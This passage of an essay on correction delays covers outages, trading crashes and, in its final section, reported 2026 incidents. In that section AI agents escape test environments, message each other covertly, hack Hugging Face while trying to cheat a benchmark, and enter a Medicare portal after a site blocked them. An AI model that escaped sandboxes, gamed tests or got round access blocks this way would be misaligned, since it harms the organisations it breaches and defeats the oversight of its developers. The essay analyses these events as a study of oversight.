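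Delta says it lost over $500 million in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract between the two companies to limit any damages to less than $10 million. *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (Romero, 2026) reports that two years after the outage, the insurer Homesite was asking a federal court to rule that it owed United Airlines nothing for the airline's losses. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* gives an estimate of $5.4 billion for the cost to all affected companies. CrowdStrike's own expenses for the incident and the lawsuits, after insurance, came to about $196 million by April 2026. Such lawsuits give a company only a weak reason to prevent the next outage, though the loss of market value may give it a stronger one.

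Other companies have had similar failures since. In November 2025, the internet company Cloudflare made a small change to a configuration file, which then grew too large, spread across the company's network and caused crashes, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*.

### One fix for every copy

Shared software can also make faults easier to correct. A city that wants drivers to stop for school buses has to change each driver's habits, whereas a company that finds a fault in its software can correct the whole fleet with one update, if the update works.

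Robotaxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, sometimes slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove past while its red lights were still flashing. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* traces the defect to software released from 20 August 2025 onwards, which Waymo began to replace on 5 November. In December, Waymo issued a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles, although it said they all had the new software already.

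The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about the updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Waymo told the district on 17 November that it had fixed the problem, but received its 20th citation on 1 December, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school, and Waymo refused.

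*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026. Fourteen of the violations came before Waymo's letter and ten in the ten weeks after it, which included the winter holidays. These numbers are small and aren't adjusted for miles driven, but there is no sign of a sharp drop. Waymo, however, told The Independent that performance had improved materially since the update.

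A violation on 12 January shows one way a software fix can miss part of a problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport safety board, describes how the car stopped correctly and then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. A software update would not have corrected the assistant's mistake, although software that gave more weight to the car's own cameras might have kept it stopped.

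In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) also reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March 2026. If that means the violations have stopped, the correction took about seven months from the release of the faulty software, even though Waymo could send an update to every car.

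A developer can correct every copy of an AI system with one fix, but this advantage reduces only the time needed to distribute the correction. The developer still has to find the cause, and a fix that addresses the wrong cause also reaches every copy. Such a fix may do harm by convincing people that the problem is over.

### How much delay a correction can bear

The formula for *H* uses a constant rate of harm. If the rate grows, the same delay leads to more harm. With the same starting values, there would be about 4,300 irreversible harms in two years, instead of 1,050, if the rate doubled every seven months, and almost 16,000 if it doubled every four months.

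Whether delayed correction can work at all also depends on the rate of growth. Engineers study this with feedback loops, in which a controller measures how far something has strayed and pushes it back. A person balancing a broom on one palm is such a controller. A long broom falls slowly enough for the hand to follow, but a pencil tips over before the hand can react.

Let *x* be the size of the deviation and *a* the rate at which it grows if nobody intervenes. The simplest correction pushes back in proportion to the deviation, with a strength *k*. Because of the delay, it responds to the deviation as it was a time *D* ago:

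d*x*/d*t* = *a* × *x*(*t*) − *k* × *x*(*t* − *D*)

The correction must be stronger than the growth, so *k* has to be larger than *a*. But if *k* is too large, the controller keeps correcting after the deviation has shrunk, overshoots, and produces larger and larger swings. Johnson gives a possible example from a stock exchange, where a batch of delayed price reports seems to have led trading programs to react to a burst of activity that was not happening.

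Between these two errors lies a range of strengths that work. At the upper end of the range, the swings neither grow nor shrink. If *y* is the frequency of the swings (in radians per unit of time) multiplied by the delay, this happens when

tan *y* = *y* / (*a* × *D*)

For angles between zero and a right angle, tan *y* is larger than *y*, so the equation has a solution there only if *a* × *D* is below 1. The range of workable strengths shrinks to nothing as *a* × *D* approaches 1, and beyond that point every strength is too weak or too strong.

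A deviation that doubles every four months grows at a rate of 0.693 / 4, or about 0.17 per month, and simple proportional correction can control it only if the delay is no longer than about 5.8 months. If the deviation doubles every seven months, the limit is about 10 months. In both cases, the correction has to take effect before an uncorrected deviation would grow to about 2.7 times its original size. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o was well within both limits. The median wait for a federal civil trial is nearly three years, which would be short enough only for a problem that took about two years or more to double.

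These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured such a growth rate for harm from AI systems. A measured growth rate for capability would not give the rate for harm, since a model that can complete tasks twice as long need not do twice as much harm. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so any growth would have to come from more copies, wider permissions or more capable successors. The limit applies only when the correction is proportional to the deviation. A company that withdraws a model completely may succeed after a longer delay, provided it can still stop the system and the harm done by then is bearable.

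A corrector that can predict may also tolerate longer delays. It uses the old measurement, the growth since then and the corrections already on their way to estimate the current deviation, then acts on that estimate as if there were no delay. With a perfect model of the system, there is no limit on the delay it can tolerate, but nothing can undo the harm done before the first correction takes effect.

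In practice the model is never perfect, and the errors grow as it deviates further from reality. Suppose a regulator has measurements that are two years old and believes that a problem doubles every seven months. It will estimate that the problem has grown about 11 times as large. If the problem really doubles every six months, it has grown 16 times as large, so an error of one month in the doubling time makes the correction about a third too small. Advance rules, which bind a company before its system acts, also depend on prediction, and they fail if legislators predict the wrong danger. A system that behaves well only while people are testing it would mislead anyone who based predictions on the tests.

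### Does AI spread slowly where mistakes are costly?

All these calculations need realistic numbers, and some researchers think the dangerous combinations rarely occur. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new technology much more slowly than engineers improve it. They expect adoption to be slower still where safety is critical. In terms of the formula, they claim that *N* and *r* stay small where *q* is large.

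Their evidence comes partly from a list of about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems still use simple, decades-old methods, partly because complex models fail in ways that testing misses. For example, the health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help doctors detect cases they haven't yet recognized.

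Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is self-driving cars. A program can learn chess within hours by playing against itself, because a lost game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improve through repeated rounds of driving and data collection, but this took over two decades because developers could not safely make each round much larger than the last. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that regulators enforce such limits and can add new ones, as they did with circuit breakers after the flash crash of 2010.

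The Waymo case partly supports them. After years of development, the school bus fault affected only about 3,000 cars, and a regulator was investigating within two months of the faulty software's release. The CrowdStrike outage fits their account less well. Hospitals and emergency phone lines may be slow to adopt new medical technology, but they run the same security software as other organizations, and the faulty update reached them within 78 minutes. A cautious institution can therefore be exposed to a fast-moving fault through software that nobody classified as safety-critical.

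AI agents could enter such institutions by the same route. An office that would never let an AI system treat a patient may well let one write code, answer emails or manage accounts on the computers that its other systems depend on. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a survey in which organisations were actively monitoring only 47% of the agents they had deployed, and another in which 17% monitored how their agents interacted with one another. They also report that the share of organisations that require IT approval before anyone deploys an AI tool has fallen from 45% to 38%. Organisations therefore seem to be adopting agents with much less caution than Narayanan and Kapoor describe for medicine and driving.

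The legal limits have also turned out weaker than the essay suggests. It cites the EU's AI Act as an example of strict requirements for high-risk uses, but the EU has since postponed most of those requirements.

The reply based on agent deployment still has a large gap. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi take their figures from other people's surveys and use them to argue for an untested monitoring system of their own design. More importantly, the figures don't distinguish agents that can only rearrange a calendar from agents that can delete a hospital's records and their backups. Even if every figure is correct, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that the second kind is rare.

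## What trading crashes show

Computer programs took over much of share trading long before anyone deployed AI agents, and strong institutions oversee that trading. Regulators can demand records, exchanges can halt trading, and prosecutors can charge traders with crimes. If slow correction can work on machine-speed systems anywhere, it should work in these markets. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and the runaway trading by the broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 are documented well enough to compare how quickly the harm occurred with how quickly the response came.

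### Twenty minutes in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Futures are contracts to trade something at a fixed price on a later date.

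The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Each contract was then worth about $55,000. Investors were already nervous about the European debt crisis, and since the morning the value of orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, without regard to price or time, and it finished in about 20 minutes. When the same company had earlier sold partly by hand and partly with programs that also took account of price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

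High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold much for long, probably bought the first of these contracts. Once they had built up about 3,300, they started selling too. Their heavy trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster, although hardly any new investors wanted to keep the contracts. The price fell by about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41.

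In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7%. Orders to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, buyers came back and the price soon began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

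By then share prices were falling too, because traders who profit from price differences between markets had bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused after a sharp price move. Their staff had to work out whether the data were wrong or a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about, and a significant number of firms withdrew from the market. Some of the remaining orders were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder offers at prices nobody expected to trade at, so a few shares changed hands for one cent and others for $100,000.

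The S&P 500 was 4.35% below the previous day's close at 2:40, 8.58% below at its lowest point, and 4.90% below at 3:00, according to slides the SEC (2010) prepared later that month. It ended the day down 3.30%. That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price 60% or more away from the 2:40 price. The agreement covered over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities.

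### The dispute over causes

The regulators made the fund's program central to their account. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected the next day. It pointed out that the fund made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and that it sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

Both claims are compatible with the regulators' figures, which show that the program sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts before the price turned. But the fund's share of all sales is a poor measure of its influence, because high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. Counting only the investors who wanted to build up or reduce a position is more informative. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers in this group sold over 80,000 contracts, net of what they bought, and the buyers bought about 50,000. The fund's 35,000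 was larger than the gap of about 30,000, so without the fund there might have been enough buyers for everyone else, although some of those buyers may have bought only because the price was falling.

The behaviour of the high-frequency traders is also open to dispute. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, used confidential records that identify the accounts on both sides of every E-mini trade. They found that high-frequency traders' holdings changed with the price, second by second, in the same way during the crash on 6 May as on the three days before. Together, the firms that bought and sold within the day never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

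The paper is not independent support for the regulators, because they based part of their report on an early version of it and some of its researchers had worked for the CFTC. Still, its result makes the crash harder to blame on a faulty program. The fast traders' programs contributed to the crash by trading as they did on any other day, so a regulator who had inspected them a day earlier would have found nothing unusual.

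Even basic facts about the fund's orders remain in dispute. Kirilenko and colleagues mention an analysis by the market data company Nanex, which said the program never placed orders that would trade immediately at the best available price. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which do trade that way. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton had already concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010), his statement on the report, that there was no single culprit.

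In 2015 the authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader from Hounslow in west London, of contributing to the crash. He had been spoofing, which means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, so that others see more supply or demand than there is. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program ran for more than four hours on the day of the crash and changed its sell orders over 81,000 times to keep them just out of reach of buyers. Only 81 contracts traded. The orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the E-mini until he cancelled them at 2:40, about five minutes before the price reached its lowest point. The court found that he contributed to the imbalance between sellers and buyers, which is a much weaker claim than saying he caused the crash.

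### From five seconds to sixteen years

On 10 June 2010, 35 days after the crash, the SEC (2010) approved the first new rule, which required all US exchanges to pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. The exchanges could start applying it the next day. This is strong evidence that regulation does not always take years. Conditions were favourable, however, because the exchanges had proposed the rules themselves and the SEC approved them as a six-month trial, at first only for companies in the S&P 500.

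Sarao's case shows what happens without such conditions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, prosecutors filed a criminal complaint on 11 February 2015 and obtained a 22-count indictment that September. Britain extradited him in November 2016, and two days later he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. The same month, the CFTC announced a court order requiring him to pay over $38 million, about a third of it profits from the scheme. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge sentenced him on 28 January 2020 to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in a London jail, and the Justice Department asked the judge not to send him back because he had helped it so much. The court issued an order for the forfeiture of about $570,000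 as late as December 2023.

The CFTC says that Sarao tried to manipulate the E-mini tens of thousands of times between April 2010 and 17 April 2015, days before it sued him. So the correction delay, measured from the crash to the end of this conduct, was almost five years. The possibility of prosecution did not deter him, presumably because he thought nobody would notice.

Prosecutors knew too little about what to look for to move faster. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* describes Sarao as only the second person to face criminal prosecution for spoofing, then a fairly new offence. After his arrest he showed officials how to recognise it, and the government reprogrammed its detection software. Prosecutors have since charged more than a dozen other people. A very slow case can therefore speed up later ones if there is still time to bring them.

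The regulators had also lacked a single record of who had placed which orders. SEC commissioner Caroline Crenshaw said the agency took ten days to gather and analyse data on the more than 19 billion shares traded on 6 May (Crenshaw, 2023). The SEC's remedy, the consolidated audit trail, would follow each order for a share across every exchange, from when a customer placed it until it was filled or cancelled.

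The SEC proposed this database on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash (SEC, *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*). It adopted the rule in July 2012, and the exchanges submitted a plan for building the system in September 2014. The SEC did not approve the plan until 15 November 2016 (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGX Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness*, 2026). The project was still unfinished in 2020, when the SEC's *Amendments to the National Market System Plan Governing the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2020) set dated milestones with financial consequences for missing them.

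The arguments since then have been about what the system costs and who controls it. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that it has 29 owners and that its running costs had grown to nearly $250 million a year. A federal appeals court struck down a 2023 order on who should pay. In November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to repeal the original rule and take over the database.

In March, the SEC (2026) had already allowed the exchanges to delete audit trail data older than three years to save money. Prosecutors took more than four and a half years to charge Sarao, so investigators who took that long now could find the records deleted. The audit trail would not have recorded his E-mini orders anyway, because it covers securities and not futures.

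CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* gives the dates of the official reports. Together with the other responses, they stretch over more than 16 years:

| Time after the crash | Response | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At the lowest price | Five-second pause in E-mini trading | CFTC and SEC |
| Same evening | Cancellation of over 20,000 trades | CFTC and SEC |
| 12 days | Preliminary staff report | CFTC |
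| 35 days | First rules for halting single shares | SEC |
| 147 days | Full staff report | CFTC |
| 4 years 9 months | Criminal complaint against Sarao | U.S. Department of Justice |
| 6 years 6 months | Sarao's guilty plea | U.S. Department of Justice |
| 6 years 6 months | Approval of the plan for the audit trail | SEC |
| 9 years 8 months | Sarao's sentence | Los Angeles Times |
| 16 years 6 months | Proposal to put the audit trail under SEC control | SEC |

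The exchanges could pause trading and cancel trades on the day of the crash because they had set up both procedures beforehand. Everything the authorities had to devise or prove afterward took at least five weeks.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost over $460 million in one morning.

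Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. This function used a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether the unused function still worked.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers to replace the old function, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked. The new code reused the setting that had once switched the old function on. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the affected orders correctly. On the eighth server, the setting started the old function, which kept sending orders because the check that should have stopped it no longer worked.

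Knight had received 212 customer orders of this kind. In about 45 minutes, the router turned them into some 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It eventually lost roughly $10 million for each minute of trading. Other investors were also affected. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

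Knight's staff could have stopped this. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the router and an error involving the old function. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw unwanted shares piling up in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. Because the account collected trades from several sources, the staff could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

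Knight's staff then tried to repair the router while it was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. Each trade happened too fast for anyone to intervene, but the episode lasted long enough for people to notice and respond. They didn't understand the fault, however, and Knight had given them no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a system they didn't understand.

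Knight's financial punishment was immediate. The trading losses pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Its parent company merged with the trading firm GETCO on 1 July 2013 to form KCG Holdings. The SEC issued its order on 16 October 2013, more than 14 months after the trading error and three and a half months after the merger.

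The order therefore came too late to correct Knight as an independent company, but it could still correct the broker, which had survived as a subsidiary of KCG. The SEC fined the broker $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software, limited its risks and responded to incidents. The review may well have been useful, but the fine can hardly have mattered much, since it was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost.

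The SEC adopted its market access rule in 2010, before Knight's failure. The rule requires brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders before they reach an exchange, and it had applied to Knight since July 2011. SEC (2013) describes the Knight case as the agency's first under the rule. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they were sufficient, but it had mostly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked as intended. It had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate, believing that the firm complied.

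### Crashes that last less than a second

The flash crash took minutes and Knight's failure took three quarters of an hour, so a person had time to react during either. Much shorter crashes are common. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for cases where, within 1.5 seconds, a price ticked in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%. They found 18,520, or at least a dozen per trading day. Some lasted only 25 thousandths of a second.

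The researchers argue that the market behaves differently when prices move too fast for people to react. The sizes of crashes and upward spikes that lasted longer than a second fitted a power law, a statistical pattern that price changes over longer periods often follow. When the researchers included shorter events, the fit broke down. They put the boundary at about 0.65 seconds for crashes and 0.95 seconds for spikes, and note that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that her king is in trouble. They think only programs influence prices below these times.

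They explain the change with a model in which *N* traders, human or machine, each look at the last *m* price moves and choose a strategy for predicting the next one. In the model there are 2^(*m*+1) different strategies, so the number of strategies per trader is

η = 2^(*m*+1) / *N*

If 1,000 traders look at the last ten moves, there are 2,048 possible strategies and η is about 2. Few traders share a strategy, so their buying and selling largely cancel out. Very fast programs have no time to process much information, so *m* must be small. If the 1,000 traders look at only the last three moves, there are 16 strategies, each shared by about 60 traders. Traders who share a strategy buy or sell together, and by the model's formulas the typical price swing is at least six times as large.

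The arithmetic is similar to that of parallel copies with a shared fault. When many traders share few strategies, the swings grow in proportion to the number of traders, but with many strategies they grow only in proportion to its square root. If the model is right, competing firms can fail simultaneously, as copies of one program can, without sharing any code, because the need for speed pushes them all towards a few simple rules. The researchers show that this crowding could cause such crashes, but they had no data on who made the trades and leave open whether it did.

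Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, looked for a cause in the market data. They applied nearly the same definition of an extreme event to 100 heavily traded US stocks in each of two years, and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. This is weak evidence of a rising trend, because 492 of the 2021 events happened on a single day in January, when investors who had bet on falling prices rushed to buy shares back. Of those, 444 were in American Airlines shares. Without that day, the 2021 total would be 969. The researchers also had to replace 19 of the 100 stocks between the two years.

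The evidence from Henrichs and colleagues points to thin liquidity, meaning that too few orders were waiting near the current price. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell tended to widen before an event began. The largest price jumps came with little trading, and most events happened just after the main trading session opened or closed, when fewer orders are usually available. In their explanation, traders cancel orders and leave a hole in the list of offers, and the next order makes the price jump across it. This can happen whether a person or a program cancels the orders. A chain of programs reacting to one another would probably need more trading than they found.

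The newer study lacked the full list of orders, so it doesn't rule out other causes. Its explanation also doesn't show that trading programs were blameless, since by 2019 they accounted for 92% of US share trading and must therefore place and cancel most of the orders. The flash crash involved a similar withdrawal on a larger scale, when firms' programs stopped trading and left only stub quotes. The newer study does weaken the idea that machine crashes need a special explanation, because a person's order can make the price jump across a gap just as a program's can.

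The two studies also give different impressions of what prices do next. Johnson and colleagues illustrate their paper with crashes that reversed almost at once. Henrichs and colleagues found that most prices stayed near the extreme they had reached for at least the next 50 to 100 trades. That many trades may take only seconds in a busy stock, so the prices may still have recovered later the same day. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that markets always correct themselves quickly.

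### How far the comparison with AI holds

None of the trading programs had values in the sense that matters for AI. The mutual fund's program sold in proportion to trading volume because somebody had set it to do so. High volume is usually a rough sign that there are plenty of buyers, but on 6 May it wasn't. The failure is a little like a model learning to pass tests instead of writing working software, except that the fund could read the program's instruction and replace it, which nobody can do with a language model's weights. Trading crashes therefore can't show whether fines or lawsuits would change what an AI system pursues.

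Sarao is in some ways a closer parallel to an AI system with bad values than any of the programs. He had aims of his own, knew that the authorities would object to them, and designed his orders to look genuine. The authorities identified his part in the crash last, after he had kept placing such orders for almost five years more. The comparison is imperfect, because a developer can inspect and test a model in ways that were not possible with Sarao. Still, his case suggests that institutions may need years to find a hidden fault, even if they respond quickly to visible ones.

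It was also lucky that much of the harm from trading crashes could be reversed. Share prices could recover because the companies were still worth about as much as they had been an hour earlier. Exchanges could cancel trades because they had a record of each one and authority over both sides. If an AI agent publishes stolen medical records, there is no comparable way to undo the disclosure.

Even in a market, cancellation repaired only part of the damage. An investor who had sold at half the earlier price got nothing back, because the exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from that price. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that many trades at badly depressed prices stood. The prospect of cancellation also made some firms that bought during the crash less willing to trade, they told regulators, because the exchanges might later cancel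 one half of a pair of trades and leave them holding the other. In September 2010 the SEC approved clearer rules on which trades the exchanges would cancel (SEC, 2010).

These differences mostly make markets an easier case than AI. Regulators had better records than they would have of most AI agents, the harm was largely financial, and the industry had its own reasons to cooperate. Even so, legal punishment took years. The quick responses succeeded, but they are harder to apply to AI. An exchange can halt trading when a price moves too far because the price is a single public number, but no such number shows that an AI system has begun to pursue the wrong goal.

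The finding about the high-frequency traders does apply to AI agents, because it doesn't depend on what the programs were for. Programs that behaved as they had on quiet days helped to produce a crash when there was an unusual seller and buyers were scarce. A developer that tests one AI agent at a time, under normal conditions, could miss the same kind of failure. Testing many agents together under stress would help, although nobody can try every combination.

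The risk of trading losses did not make Knight check its eighth server, because nobody there had imagined the fault. Few penalties could be more certain or immediate than a trading loss, and this one nearly destroyed the firm. The case gives some reason to doubt that firms will behave well because they expect to pay for their mistakes. But one failure is little evidence of how many others the fear of loss has prevented, and brokers that took more care do not appear in SEC orders. Knight at least had to bear its own trading losses, whereas a developer whose AI agent harms a stranger may never have to pay.

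Knight also had a warning. In October 2011, after a weekend test, one of its trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a list. It did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Ten months later one of them did, and Knight lost about 60 times as much. Small AI failures will teach developers how to avoid large ones only if firms draw broad lessons from them.

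## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show

The programs behind the flash crash followed rules that people had written. The AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 were language models whose behaviour came from training, so they test the speed objection more directly. If premise 1 is right, correcting them should have taken months or years, and if premise 2 is right, they could have done much harm in the meantime. In the best-documented incidents, the agents belonged to OpenAI or Anthropic, which were training or testing them at the time.

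### Two and a half days at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Many copies of the models worked on the test as agents, in an environment that should have had no internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents got out of that environment and looked for ways to pass the test without solving its tasks. From Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

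About 1,200 agents exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings adds that the agents took only four hours to find a way of cheating that worked across the whole test, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

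The agents copied four private collections of code and some internal data. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to the tests, according to Hugging Face's findings in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. According to its technical report of 26 August, an internal team noticed around 26 May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on duty traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a shared service, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again by another route.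 The managers responsible for such incidents did not yet understand what the messages meant, just as people at Knight Capital had not recognised 97 emails as warnings.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It contained the attack, reported it to the police and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July another alarm flagged activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and staff began to stop the test five and a half hours later. On 20 July the two companies compared evidence and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident the following day. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from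 it.

The authorities took longer. In August a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's statement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, refers to a model that OpenAI had "released", although OpenAI had used it only internally. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. On 29 September a public interest law group sued OpenAI, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). The group wants a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). California served a subpoena at the end of September and filed its own suit on 16 November.

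The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so it is unlikely to have been a response to the attack.

### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

In June an OpenAI agent was researching what Australia spends on medicines. After a website blocked it from some of the data, it got into an old portal of Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It copied unpublished statistics and internal files, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the access occurred on 18 June, and that OpenAI said it had found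 no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records.

OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, while reviewing what its models had done in training. It told the agency 30 days later, on 10 September, in an email to a general address for reports of security flaws. That delay was twice the longest reporting limit in California, New York and the EU, though those limits may not have covered this incident. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, but the government received no formal notice until a week later, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

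At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's head of strategy, Jason Kwon, admitted that the company's response was not good enough. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including mandatory standards, a new regulator and possibly a crime of failing to prevent an AI system from doing such things. The government hopes to pass the new legislation in early 2027. The agent had broken no current Australian law, the police had opened no investigation, and Head Topics reports that OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences.

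### Pauses, and a repeat in September

Other developers had the same problem. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package made by one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, and Google confirmed that breaches had also occurred during its tests. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving across all the major developers.

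OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, two days after it published its report on Hugging Face. Anthropic halted cybersecurity tests run by outsiders and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

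On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run escaped again and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within minutes but didn't automatically stop the run, which continued for another two hours until staff intervened, according to California's complaint as IBTimes UK describes it. Under OpenAI's August plan, staff were supposed to pause a run if they could not rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes.

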